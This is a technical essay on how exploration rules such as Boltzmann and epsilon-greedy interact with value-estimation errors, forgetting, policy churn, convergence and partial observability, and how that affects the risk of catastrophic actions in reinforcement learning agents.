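Q-learning tends to overestimate values because its target uses the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance. The higher estimate is +1 in three cases out of four, so on average it is 0.5 too high. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate among four equally good actions is too high by 1.03σ on average, and the highest among 18 by 1.82σ.

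The bias also builds up from step to step, since each target includes the bias in the next state's estimated value. If taking the maximum adds a bias of b at every step, the total bias approaches γb/(1 − γ), which is 99b when γ = 0.99.

The bias changes the gaps between action values because it doesn't raise them all equally. It is largest for actions that lead to states whose values are noisy, and those tend to be states the agent has seldom visited. A rarely tried action also has a noisy estimate of its own. In a table, this noise shrinks roughly as 1/√N over N tries. In a network, updates for other states and actions keep shifting the estimate, and only new tries of the action reliably correct it. The network's estimate for a catastrophic action that the agent avoids is therefore among its least accurate.

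When there are many actions to choose from, a single overestimate can lead a greedy agent to choose a bad one. Suppose the agent knows that one action is worth exactly 10, while 17 rarely tried actions are each worth 5 and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that at least one of the 17 looks better than 10 is 57%. A greedy agent then takes that action and corrects the estimate, which is a reasonable way to learn unless the action is catastrophic.

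*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) lists corrections for biased values among the early improvements to DQN. One of them, DoubleDQN, uses one copy of the network to pick the next action in the target and another to evaluate it. An error then has to appear in both copies to inflate the target by the full amount. However, the agent still chooses its actions by comparing noisy estimates, so it still favours actions that the network overrates.

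### Forgetting a danger

A network can also lose an estimate that was once good. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) built a deliberately simple task, Adventure Seeker, to show this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the player's position, so it is greatest high up on the right, but going past either end is a fatal fall.

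The solution is to move right when below some threshold and left when above it. A DQN agent with 128 hidden units soon learned a good policy and stopped falling. With further training, its policy collapsed into always moving right, and the agent went over the edge again. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a perfect policy never drops the pole, but the DQN agent settled into a constant rate of failures.

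This happens because DQN trains on random samples from a replay buffer of its recent experience. Once the agent avoids the edge, it records no new falls, and the old ones eventually drop out of the buffer. After that, no samples lower the network's estimate of the value of moving right near the edge, while samples from the rest of the slope keep training it to rate moving right as better.

An agent that rarely falls therefore loses the examples its network needs to keep estimating the danger correctly. If a Boltzmann agent has a one in 100 million chance of falling at each exposed step and the buffer holds a million steps, the buffer will almost certainly contain no falls after the first million safe steps. An epsilon-greedy agent that stays near the edge keeps recent examples in its buffer because it continues to fall.

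Lipton and colleagues argue that large penalties do not solve the problem, because the penalty disappears from the buffer along with the fall, but they did not test this separately. A larger penalty should at least delay the failure, since the network's errors have a wider gap in value to close. Keeping all past experience is not enough either, because falls become an ever smaller share of it. With 14 falls among ten million stored steps, a random batch of 32 would include a fall about once every 22,000 updates.

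Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to estimate the probability that a state leads to catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. The agent stores the states just before each catastrophe in a danger buffer and the other states in a safe buffer. The second network trains on equal numbers from both, so danger states make up half of its training data even when they are rare. The method subtracts λF(s′) from the Q-learning target, where F(s′) is the second network's estimate for the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

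In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and λ = 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20; with a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps, but others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the second network gave a warning only in the last five moves before a failure, too late for the agent to save the pole.

Warning an agent before a catastrophe seems to matter as much as making it remember past ones. Lipton and colleagues tried training DQN more often on catastrophic states, without a second network, but this brought no improvement. All their agents used epsilon-greedy exploration, so intrinsic fear could not reduce the probability of a random bad move. It probably helped by keeping the agents in states where one bad move was not fatal. For a Boltzmann agent, it would also widen the gap in estimated value between safe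 actions and those that lead into danger.

Lipton and colleagues tested intrinsic fear on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. It raised the reward in all three. The agent lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* it lost them at about the same rate as DQN.

The method also has a proven limit on how much average reward it gives up. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an optimal policy spends at most a fraction p of its time in danger states, a correct fear model reduces the average reward by at most λp. With λ = 40, this guarantee is informative only if p is below 2.5%. Intrinsic fear prevents repeat catastrophes but not the first ones, because the second network needs examples to learn from.

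### Policy churn

Forgetting in Adventure Seeker took a long stretch of training, but the greedy action can also change from one update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) found that a single update on 15 Atari games changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000.

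At this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. Most of these changes are not improvements. In *Pong*, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent had stopped getting better.

Schaul and colleagues found that churn remained when they fixed the training data and when they replaced the moving Q-learning targets with actual returns, but dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They hypothesize that churn needs both a flexible model in which any update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Small gaps between action values contribute too, since a method that artificially lowers the values of all but the best action reduced churn substantially.

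Churn can produce exploration. DoubleDQN performed well on many games when ε decayed as usual for the first 2% of training and was then set to 0. With the same schedule, performance collapsed in most games when the agent chose its actions with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames.

Setting ε to 0 therefore does not stop a deep Q-learning agent from exploring, because its greedy action can still change. The ε/m bound does not limit this risk, since it applies only to non-greedy actions. Suppose that one in a million changes of the greedy action makes a catastrophic action greedy, and that this action stays greedy for about as long as others do. It is then greedy about a millionth of the time, so the expected number of catastrophes in a million exposed steps is about one, even without random exploration.

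Churn may nevertheless be less dangerous than random exploration. Schaul and colleagues suggest that it probably favours actions that are nearly optimal according to the current values, which would help when some actions are deadly. They did not count deadly choices, and their conjecture is most plausible while the network's estimate for the deadly action is still accurate. If further training has erased that low estimate, the deadly action can also look nearly optimal.

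Boltzmann exploration should smooth out many of these switches in the highest-valued action, because its probabilities barely change when two nearly tied actions swap rank. The estimated values still fluctuate, though, and this raises the average risk because the gap between a safe action and a catastrophic one is occasionally small.

Tang and Berseth took up the question in 2024 and gave an approximate formula for how much an update in one place changes a value in another. An update for action a in state s changes the value of another action b in another state u by about

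change in Q(u,b) ≈ α · d · k

Here α is the learning rate, d is the difference between the target and the old estimate for a in s, and k measures how much the two values depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a table, k is 0 for two different entries. In a network it usually isn't, so when d is not 0, updating the estimate for a in s usually raises or lowers the catastrophic action's value too. If these changes raised it by 0.001 per update on average, they would close a gap of 10 in 10,000 updates.

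In the formula, individual pushes cause churn, and their accumulation causes forgetting when no new data counteract them. Tang and Berseth also show that the changes compound. A changed value alters the next target and can alter the agent's choice of action, and both affect the following update. Their method, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing the network's outputs on a separate batch of data during each update. It reduced churn and improved learning in several kinds of agent, including agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

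Reducing churn can help even if churn provides exploration. Schaul and colleagues had already found that agents need only a small part of it. Agents that acted with a copy of the network refreshed about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit. A designer can probably remove much of the churn without making the agent explore poorly. For safety, the batch that CHAIN holds steady could include known dangerous states, although this would also preserve any wrong values for those states.

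### Chattering

Churn comes from very flexible models. Models that are too simple have a different problem, in which the agent's behaviour changes the values and the new values change its behaviour back. In an example Gordon described in 1996, the agent chooses U or L from the starting state. U leads to a state where the only move earns −2, and L leads to one where the only move earns −1. The model has separate values for U and L, but one shared value for the two final moves.

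Suppose that ε = 0.1 and U is the greedy action. The agent takes U 95% of the time, and the shared value falls towards −1.95. The estimate for U falls faster than the estimate for L because the agent updates it on most episodes. L then looks better, so the agent switches to it, and the shared value rises towards −1.05. Since both estimates learn from the same shared value, neither stays higher permanently, and a few unlucky results are enough to make the agent switch again. This repeated switching is called chattering.

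*On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2023) repeated the experiment with SARSA and a mixture of 10% uniform choice and 90% softmax. At a temperature of 0.01, the values chattered. Multiplying the rewards by 0.1, which has the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.1, stopped the chattering. With rewards four times as large, the values chattered but did not diverge. Each result comes from a single run.

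The steady values are no safer than the chattering ones. For the expected updates to be zero, the estimates for U and L must both equal the shared value. The two actions are then tied, so the agent takes each half the time, and all three values are −1.5. With the correct values, the gap would be 1, and the softmax at τ = 0.01 would practically never choose U. But each estimate is off by 0.5, exactly half the gap, which is the point at which errors can cancel it. More training cannot help, because the model has no way to represent the difference between the two final states. (Here the designer merged them. An agent whose sensors cannot tell two states apart faces a similar problem, which the next section covers.)

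Proofs that SARSA converges with a linear model, which estimates each value as a weighted sum of features, have usually required a high temperature. Zhang and colleagues point out that this forces the policy to be close to uniform. For example, if the temperature is ten times the largest possible difference between action values, the worst of four actions has a softmax probability of at least 0.23.

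Their own theorem limits the ratio of reward size to temperature, so the temperature can be low if the rewards are small enough. It guarantees only that the parameters approach a bounded region. A small ratio makes learning more stable, but the safety bound requires the gap to be large compared with the temperature.

### Settling on a poor policy

A wrong ranking can also become permanent. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a variant of DQN with a linear model on a task with two states and two actions. The model could represent the true values exactly, and the agent began with a nearly optimal policy. Of three runs from the same starting point, one reached the optimal policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third kept switching between two poor policies.

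To explain this, Gopalan and Thoppe divide the space of possible parameters into regions, one for each greedy policy. Inside a region, the agent's behaviour is fixed and the expected update moves the parameters towards a single point. If that point lies in the same region, the parameters can settle there. Otherwise, they cross into another region, where the agent behaves differently and the expected update moves them towards a different point.

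At a boundary the direction of the expected update changes abruptly, so an ordinary differential equation cannot describe how the parameters move. Gopalan and Thoppe use a differential inclusion, which allows a set of directions at one point, in this case any weighted average of the directions on either side. When the expected updates on both sides point towards the boundary, the parameters slide along it until the two updates cancel. There the agent keeps switching between two greedy policies, which explains the third run and chattering more generally.

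In another of their examples, Q-learning always ends up at the same point, where the greedy policy is the worst of the four possible policies. If that policy included a catastrophic action, an agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 would take it 95% of the time. More data would not correct this, because the data come from the policy that keeps the estimates wrong. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that Q-learning with a table does not get stuck this way.

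### The tamed Gibbs policy

The parameters sometimes grow without limit, and then no error bound e exists. Meyn (2023) gives an example in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism* with seven states, two actions and a linear model. With ε = 0.5, Q-learning converged at a discount factor of 0.95 and diverged at 0.99. Much smaller values of ε restored convergence at 0.99, so in this case less random exploration was better for both learning and safety.

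Meyn then proves that a modified form of Boltzmann exploration, the tamed Gibbs policy, keeps the parameters bounded. (Gibbs is another name for the softmax distribution.) If ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector, the temperature is

τ = ‖θ‖/κ whenever ‖θ‖ is at least 1

where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. The inverse temperature 1/τ therefore shrinks as the parameters grow. The agent also makes a random choice with a small probability ε.

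At a fixed temperature, growing parameters would widen the gaps between the actions' estimated values and make the softmax nearly greedy, so its behaviour would change abruptly when the two highest-valued actions swapped order. Under the tamed policy, doubling all the parameters doubles both the gaps and the temperature, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. This keeps the expected updates smooth enough for the proof even when the parameters are very large.

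But it also limits how unlikely any action can become. In a linear model, each action value is the sum of the parameters multiplied by the action's features. If no feature vector is longer than L, two values in the same state can differ by at most 2L‖θ‖. Dividing by the temperature cancels ‖θ‖, so the gap is never more than 2Lκ temperatures wide. From the one-step lower bound, with uniform random choices, it follows that

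P(a | s) ≥ (1 − ε) exp(−2Lκ)/m + ε/m

Neither term depends on the rewards. Raising the penalty for a catastrophe widens its gap, but the probability cannot fall below this floor. Multiplying every reward by the same number eventually has no effect, since the temperature grows along with the values. Because of the floor, an agent that keeps reaching states where the catastrophic action is available, with κ and ε fixed, will eventually take it with probability 1.

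The probability may be far above the floor. Suppose κ = 20 and the catastrophic action has a gap of 10. When ‖θ‖ is 10, the temperature is 0.5 and the softmax gives the action a probability of at most two in a billion. If the agent later learns large values for other features and ‖θ‖ reaches 100, the temperature rises to 5 and the bound to 0.14. The agent is then more likely to take the action, although the gap is still 10.

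The conflict is less severe in a finite run. Meyn's theorem requires a large κ, and increasing κ lowers both the softmax part of the floor and the temperature. The theorem also requires ε to be positive but small, below about 0.0001 when γ = 0.99. A designer who knew how large the parameters could become could choose κ and ε to meet a risk budget. But the theorem limits the parameters only in the long run, not early in training. It also does not guarantee that the estimated gap is correct.

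### What recent convergence results guarantee

Parameters that stay bounded can still fail to converge, or converge to wrong values. Research in 2025 and 2026 has examined when Q-learning with a linear model avoids these problems.

*Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a condition on the features and the data under which Q-learning converges to a single solution. The proof assumes that the agent's exploration does not depend on its values, so an agent that learns an action is catastrophic will keep taking it at the same rate throughout training. Lim and Lee also give an example where the condition holds but the solution leads to a suboptimal policy. With epsilon-greedy exploration, the number of solutions can depend on ε. In one example, a larger ε creates a solution whose policy is optimal, but Q-learning cannot reach that solution.

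The condition always holds if the designer adds strong enough regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero. However, this shrinks the learned values of rarely tried actions most, an effect that is easiest to calculate when the values are stored in a table. If a fraction f of the training data concerns a fatal action with penalty H, and η is the strength of the regularisation, the learned value is −H · f/(f + η). With H = 10, f = 0.0001 and η = 0.01, that is about −0.1. The same regularisation would shrink the immediate reward of an action that makes up a tenth of the data by only about 9%. Regularisation can therefore make learning converge while removing nearly all of the penalty that protects the agent.

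For exploration that does depend on the values, *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2026) proves the first rates at which linear Q-learning converges with probability 1. The parameters converge to a bounded set, as they did for SARSA, and can keep moving within it. This result helps with safety only if every point in the set gives errors smaller than half the catastrophic action's gap, which the theorem does not establish.

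Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, show that better guarantees require much stronger assumptions. Under the tamed Gibbs policy, they prove convergence only for models with a single parameter, and even then there may be several end points. They also construct a task with two states and two actions in which a two-parameter model can represent the true values exactly, but learning has two stable end points.

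In their example, the estimates at the second end point are far from the true values, which are costs, so lower is better. In one state, the better action has a true cost of 2.9 and the other 4.9, but the estimates at this end point are about 8.5 and 3.6, so the worse action appears better by about 5. At κ = 20 and ε = 0.001, the agent takes the worse action more than 99.9% of the time if its random choices are uniform. The mistake only raises costs in this example, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how bad the preferred action is.

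When Mehta and Meyn made the agent choose entirely at random, the wrong end point disappeared and the values were almost right. They know of no theory that explains this, and they note ample theory against purely random exploration in most cases. Purely random exploration would also give a catastrophic action a probability of one half at every exposed step.

They suggest training several times and keeping the best result. In an illustration with 500 runs, they chose a starting point from which about half the runs ended at each solution. In a simulator, repeated training only takes more computing time. On physical equipment, every run also risks a catastrophe. If each run has a 1% chance of one, the chance of at least one in 500 independent runs is 99.3%.

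## When the agent cannot see the full state

More data and a better model cannot correct an estimate if the agent's sensors leave out the fact that makes an action dangerous. A state, in the strict sense, has the Markov property, meaning that it contains everything about the past that helps predict what happens next. An observation contains only what the sensors measure. If observations omit part of the state, the environment is partially observable, and researchers model it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

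State aliasing occurs when different true states give the agent the same observation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) uses a maze in which all the ordinary squares look alike. The agent does not know where it started, and a move sometimes carries it two squares instead of one. It recognises a trap only once it is inside, where it loses 1,000 points and cannot get out.

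### A hazard behind a door

Suppose a delivery robot stands at a closed swing door and can either wait or go through. Waiting is worth 0. Going is worth 1 if the way is clear, but in 5% of cases someone is standing behind the door, and going is then worth −30. Either choice ends the episode. The robot's camera shows the same door in both cases, so a table of values has only one entry for going, and with enough data it settles at the average:

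0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−30) = −0.55

The gap is therefore 0.55 instead of 30. At τ = 1, a Boltzmann robot goes through the door about 37% of the time, including when someone is behind it. If it could see the person, it would go through in about 1 in 10 trillion such cases. An epsilon-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 would go through in 5% of them, whether or not it could see the person.

If the designer sets the penalty at 10 instead of 30, the average rises to 0.45 and going becomes the greedy action. The table gives the probability that the robot goes when someone is behind the door.

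| Penalty | Person visible? | Boltzmann, τ = 1 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No | 37% | 5% |
| 30 | Yes | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| 10 | No | 61% | 95% |
| 10 | Yes | 0.005% | 5% |

The ε/m bound still covers the epsilon-greedy robot's random choices but not its greedy ones, which make up most of the 95%. The Boltzmann bound also holds, but only for the gap between the averages. That gap may be far smaller than the gap in the dangerous state, or even have the opposite sign.

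The 5% figure for a penalty of 30 also assumes that the estimate stays near −0.55. As with the shortcut that rarely causes an accident, harmless tries can raise the estimate above 0, so that going becomes the greedy action. At a learning rate of 0.1, this takes only five harmless tries in a row.

In general, if the hazard is present in a fraction p of cases, the penalty is H and the gain from going safely is g, the gap is

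pH − (1 − p)g

So the rarer a hazard is, the less Boltzmann exploration protects against it when it is present. To restore the original example's gap of 30, the designer would have to raise the penalty to 619, but then the robot would practically never go through any door. Lowering the temperature has the same drawback. Over 10,000 decisions, about 500 of them with someone behind the door, a risk budget of 1% requires a temperature of about 0.05, at which the robot goes through the door roughly once in 50,000 decisions.

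Neither adjustment can separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones, because any rule that uses only the current observation makes the robot equally likely to go in both. The person is already behind the door when the robot chooses, and a better sensor would reveal this. In the shortcut example, by contrast, chance decided the outcome after the agent acted.

### How behaviour changes the average

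Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) worked out what Q-learning learns from such observations in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. If the agent follows a fixed policy that gives every action some probability, and keeps returning to every state, the values converge to the solution of

Q(X,a) = Σ_s P(s | X,a) [R(s,a) + γ Σ_X′ P(X′ | s,a) max_b Q(X′,b)]

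Here X is the current observation, X′ the next one and R(s,a) the expected reward. P(s | X,a) is how often, in the long run, the true state is s when the agent observes X and takes action a. This frequency depends on the policy the agent follows while learning, so the values Q-learning reaches can depend on that policy too. If the agent could observe the full state, Q-learning would reach the same values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

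Suppose the delivery robot uses two corridors with identical doors. Someone is behind 9% of the doors in the busy corridor and 1% of those in the quiet one. If the robot uses both corridors equally, someone is behind 5% of the doors it reaches, as before, and it learns a value of −0.55 for going through. If it then makes nine-tenths of its trips in the quiet corridor, the share falls to 1.8% and the learned value rises to 0.44. An epsilon-greedy robot then goes through the doors 95% of the time in both corridors, even though going through is worth −1.79 in the busy one. Using the busy corridor less has made the robot more likely to go through a door when it is there.

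*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) studies Q-learning with a reward for keeping the policy random, which makes the best policy a softmax over the values. Under a fixed behaviour policy, the values converge to the same average, which depends on how often that policy meets each hidden state. For the robot at the door, the final softmax at τ = 1 would still go 37% of the time.

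### When random choice beats a fixed rule

Hidden states also change which policies are worth looking for. When the agent sees the full state, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. Singh and colleagues showed in 1994 that this can fail for an agent without memory. Their example has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. A is correct in one state and B in the other. The correct action earns R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns −R and leaves it where it is.

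An agent that always chooses A earns R at most once, then earns −R on every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at best 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing by a fair coin gives an expected return of 0. Alternating between A and B earns at least 8, but the agent has to remember its last action. If it could see the state, it would earn 10. All of these differences can be made arbitrarily large by increasing R, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no basis for hoping that performance degrades gracefully as more of the state becomes hidden.

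Boltzmann exploration can represent the coin toss. If the agent chooses A and B equally often, it spends half its time in each state, so the two actions have equal values and the agent keeps choosing them equally often at any temperature. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the greedy action 95% of the time, and it loses an average of 0.81 per step for as long as that action stays greedy.

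The coin toss is best only in expected reward, though. If −R stood for an injury, the best policy without memory would cause one on half of its steps.

### Fixed points

A convergence proof for a fixed behaviour policy does not cover agents that choose actions using the values they are still learning. For these agents, it matters whether a fixed point exists, meaning a set of values such that, if the agent acts on them, learning from the resulting experience would, on average, leave them unchanged.

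To see how a fixed point can be missing, suppose the hidden hazard is an overheated motor. Going earns 1 when the motor is cool and −30 when it is hot, and γ is 0, so only the immediate reward counts. The share of hot cases rises linearly with how often the robot goes, from 2% when it goes 5% of the time to 6% when it goes 95% of the time.

Under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1, a robot that mostly waits finds that going is worth 0.38 on average, so going becomes the greedy action. Once it mostly goes, the average falls to −0.86 and waiting becomes greedy again, so the greedy action keeps switching. This resembles Gordon's chattering example, except that here the sensors, rather than the model, merge the states.

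*On the Existence of Fixed Points for Q-Learning and Sarsa* (Perkins and Pendrith, 2002) proves that both algorithms always have fixed points under partial observability if the action probabilities are a continuous function of the values. Boltzmann exploration meets this condition at any temperature above zero. Epsilon-greedy does not, because its probabilities jump when the two highest values swap order, so a fixed point may not exist.

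A fixed point of Boltzmann exploration isn't necessarily safe. For the robot with the hidden motor temperature, the fixed point at τ = 1 has the robot going 46% of the time, and the average is −0.18. At τ = 0.01, it still goes 33% of the time. Lowering τ further hardly helps, because going less often would cool the motor and make going look worthwhile again, so the values of going and not going stay almost tied.

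The existence result did not establish that learning converges, as Perkins and Precup point out in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*. They prove convergence for a related method, in which the agent uses SARSA to evaluate one policy until the values settle, and only then changes the policy. The features it uses may merge several states into one. The policies converge to a single limit if every action keeps at least some fixed minimum probability and the action probabilities respond only weakly to changes in the values.

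Both conditions work against safety. Because every action has a minimum probability, the agent is certain to take a catastrophic action eventually if it stays available forever. The second condition, which limits how strongly the policy responds to action values, can also keep that action likely. With two actions, a softmax changes its probabilities by at most 1/(4τ) for each unit change in the difference between their values. If convergence required a limit of one percentage point per unit, τ would have to be at least 25, and an action valued 10 units below the other would still have a probability of 0.40. Perkins and Precup don't give the limit, which depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent does not know. They suggest starting with a policy that responds strongly to action values and switching to weaker ones if the values fail to settle. The proof also assumes that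 the agent can always return to every state.

### What memory and beliefs can repair

If past observations contain clues about the hidden state, the agent can use them. The most complete way is to keep a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible true state, and update it by Bayes' rule after every action and observation.

Suppose the delivery robot has a motion alarm that sounds 90% of the time when someone is behind the door and 10% of the time when nobody is. After an alarm, the probability of a person rises from 5% to 32%, and going is worth about −9.0. If the alarm stays silent, the probability falls to 0.6%, and going is worth 0.82. At τ = 1, the robot goes in about 7% of the cases where someone is there, down from 37% without the alarm. Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the alarm failing to sound when someone is there.

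The alarm has the opposite effect under epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1. Going becomes the greedy action after silence, so the chance of going when someone is there rises from 5% to 14%. The robot earns more on average because it uses the clear doorways, but it hits more people. A purely greedy robot would go in 10% of the dangerous cases, the alarm's miss rate. A second, independent reading would cut this to 1% but leave the Boltzmann figure at about 7%, because one alarm and one silence cancel out and return the value of going to −0.55. If both readings miss the same people, for instance because of a blind spot in the sensor, the second reading doesn't help either rule.

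Beliefs therefore remove the dependence on the agent's past behaviour, but the gap is still an average over the states that remain possible. The agent also needs to know the transition and observation probabilities to apply Bayes' rule. As Sinha and colleagues note, an agent that is still learning about its environment doesn't have them. Carr and colleagues track only the belief support, the set of states that are possible at all. This requires knowing which transitions and observations can occur, but not how likely they are. The price is caution: with an alarm that sometimes misses people, silence never removes the person from the set. (A later section covers shields, which use such sets to block actions.)

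Most deep reinforcement learning agents have no model of the environment. They either take the last few observations as input (frame stacking) or use a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step. Sinha and colleagues point out that neither generally provides a true state. Two situations that require different actions can leave the same contents in memory, and the agent then averages over them.

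Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, bound the error that comes from remembering only the last l steps. They assume filter stability, which means that each new action and observation shrinks the influence of the earlier history on the belief by at least a factor of 1 − κ. If rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's expected total reward or cost is at most

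2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the totals lie between 0 and 10. To bring the bound below 1, the agent must remember 8 steps if κ = 0.5 and 51 if κ = 0.1. With five possible observations and four possible actions, a table covering 8 steps already needs entries for more than 100 billion histories.

Filter stability fails when a warning appears only once but stays relevant. Suppose a robot passes a sign at the entrance warning of a wet floor ahead, and nothing repeats the warning. If the robot remembers only 8 steps, it has lost the warning by the ninth. A recurrent network could retain it for longer, but the network has to learn that the sign is worth remembering. Unless someone builds in that knowledge, the network learns it from runs in which the robot passed the sign and then had an accident.

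Exploration can also damage the agent's memory. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling give the agent extra actions that set and clear bits in an external memory, which it reads as part of its next observation. Suppose such an agent has four moves, one action that sets a warning bit and one that clears it. With ε = 0.1, random draws alone have a 49% chance of clearing the bit at least once in 40 steps.

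No form of memory helps if the agent never observes the warning sign. If the alarm sounded equally often whether or not someone was there, Bayes' rule would leave the probability that someone was there at 5% after any number of readings. The only remedies are a better sensor, an action that gathers information (such as opening the door slowly), or a restriction set by someone who knows about the danger.

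### Failures during training

In recent experiments, Carr and colleagues counted safety violations under partial observability, but they didn't compare the two exploration rules. They trained agents with five deep learning algorithms, including DQN, on four tasks: the maze with traps, a rover that must not run out of fuel, an escape from a faster robot, and an interception. Without a shield, the agents broke the safety rules on average 3,153 times during learning and another 1,023 times afterwards, while agents with a shield never broke them. They note that a state estimator alone does not enforce safe exploration, and that agents that keep exploring after training can still violate safety. Their totals don't separate random choices from greedy ones, so we can't tell from them how many violations a smaller ε would have prevented.

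Zaccaria and colleagues measured how memory length affects safety on a 7 × 7 grid. The agent sees only one of five labels, such as "edge" or "near-hazard", and one time in ten the label is drawn at random. Reaching the goal earns reward, and each step in an unsafe cell costs 1. The limit on the expected discounted cost is 0.692. The policy starts uniform, and each update multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of its scaled value, so the policy behaves like a softmax over accumulated values. The figures below are averages over the 10,000 policies the agent went through in training.

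| Steps remembered | Cost above the limit, with a cost penalty | Cost above the limit, reward only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.682 | 1.158 |
| 1 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.331 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 1.504 |
| 4 | 0.237 | 0.922 |

With a penalty that grew whenever the cost exceeded the limit, each added step of memory made training safer, though even four steps did not bring the average cost within the limit. Without the penalty, adding memory did not steadily improve safety. An agent that gets no reward for avoiding unsafe cells can use better memory to reach the goal faster, even if the route runs through them. The algorithm calculated its values exactly from a model of the grid, so an agent that had to learn them from experience would probably do worse.

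Zaccaria and colleagues also estimated how much less an agent that already knows the grid earns when it cannot see the full state. With full observation, the best policy within the limit earns 4.16. With the noisy labels, a planner that tracked the full belief earned 3.43 at about the same cost, partly because it kept to the edge of the grid when it was unsure where it was.

Other recent safety research assumes that the agent can see the danger. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) starts from a partially observable problem but assumes that each observation has the Markov property and includes a measurement of the distance to the nearest violation, a measurement that the robot at the closed door does not have.

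## Softmax sampling in entropy-regularised agents and language-model agents

The agents described so far estimate action values and apply an exploration rule to them. Many current systems instead train a neural network to output the policy directly. The network gives each action a score called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the agent explores by sampling from them. The Boltzmann bound still holds, with gaps between logits in place of gaps between values. But a logit gap reflects how much more likely training has made one action than another, which may have little to do with how bad either action is.

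### How policy gradients set the logits

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe REINFORCE as the foundational policy-gradient method. It makes an action more likely if it earns more than a baseline, and less likely if it earns less. With one state and the policy's average reward as the baseline, the expected change in an action's logit z is

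change in z_a = η p_a (R_a − R̄)

where η is the learning rate, p_a the action's current probability, R_a its expected reward and R̄ the policy's average reward. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, use the same expression to model how language models learn from their own answers.

Because of the factor p_a, the logit of a rare action hardly changes. Suppose two actions differ in reward by Δ and both logits start at 0. After n steps, the worse action's probability is roughly 1/(2ηΔn). With η = 0.01 and Δ = 10, this is about five in a million after a million steps, during which the agent takes the action about 65 times. A penalty that raises Δ to 100 reduces the number of tries to about eight and divides the final probability by ten. For a Boltzmann agent with correct values and τ = 1, the same change would lower the probability from 0.00005 to about 10⁻⁴⁴.

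### The entropy bonus

Many policy-gradient agents also get a bonus for staying unpredictable. The designer adds αH to the objective, where H = −Σ p ln p is the policy's entropy and α scales the bonus. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021) explains that this regularisation keeps the policy from becoming overconfident, so every action has a chance of being selected.

With the entropy bonus, the best policy in a single state is the Boltzmann policy with τ = α. The worse action's final probability therefore depends exponentially on the gap again, but the bonus stops it from falling further. In the example with a gap of 10, that probability settles at 0.00005 when α = 1, while plain REINFORCE would already have lowered it to a tenth of that after a million steps.

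### Soft actor-critic and its target entropy

Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, extend this idea to many states. Soft actor-critic, or SAC, trains one network to estimate soft action values, which count future entropy as well as future reward, and another to output the policy. The value of a state is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [Q(s,a) − α ln π(a | s)]

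and each update moves the policy π towards probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/α). With a finite list of actions, SAC can match this Boltzmann distribution exactly. For continuous actions such as joint torques, it uses a simpler distribution, often a Gaussian, that comes as close as possible. (The usual counterpart of epsilon-greedy for continuous actions, according to Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, is a deterministic policy with Gaussian noise added.)

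At a fixed α, SAC is selective about when it acts randomly, which is desirable for safety. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) found that SAC policies act randomly where the choice of action makes little difference to the return and purposefully where it matters.

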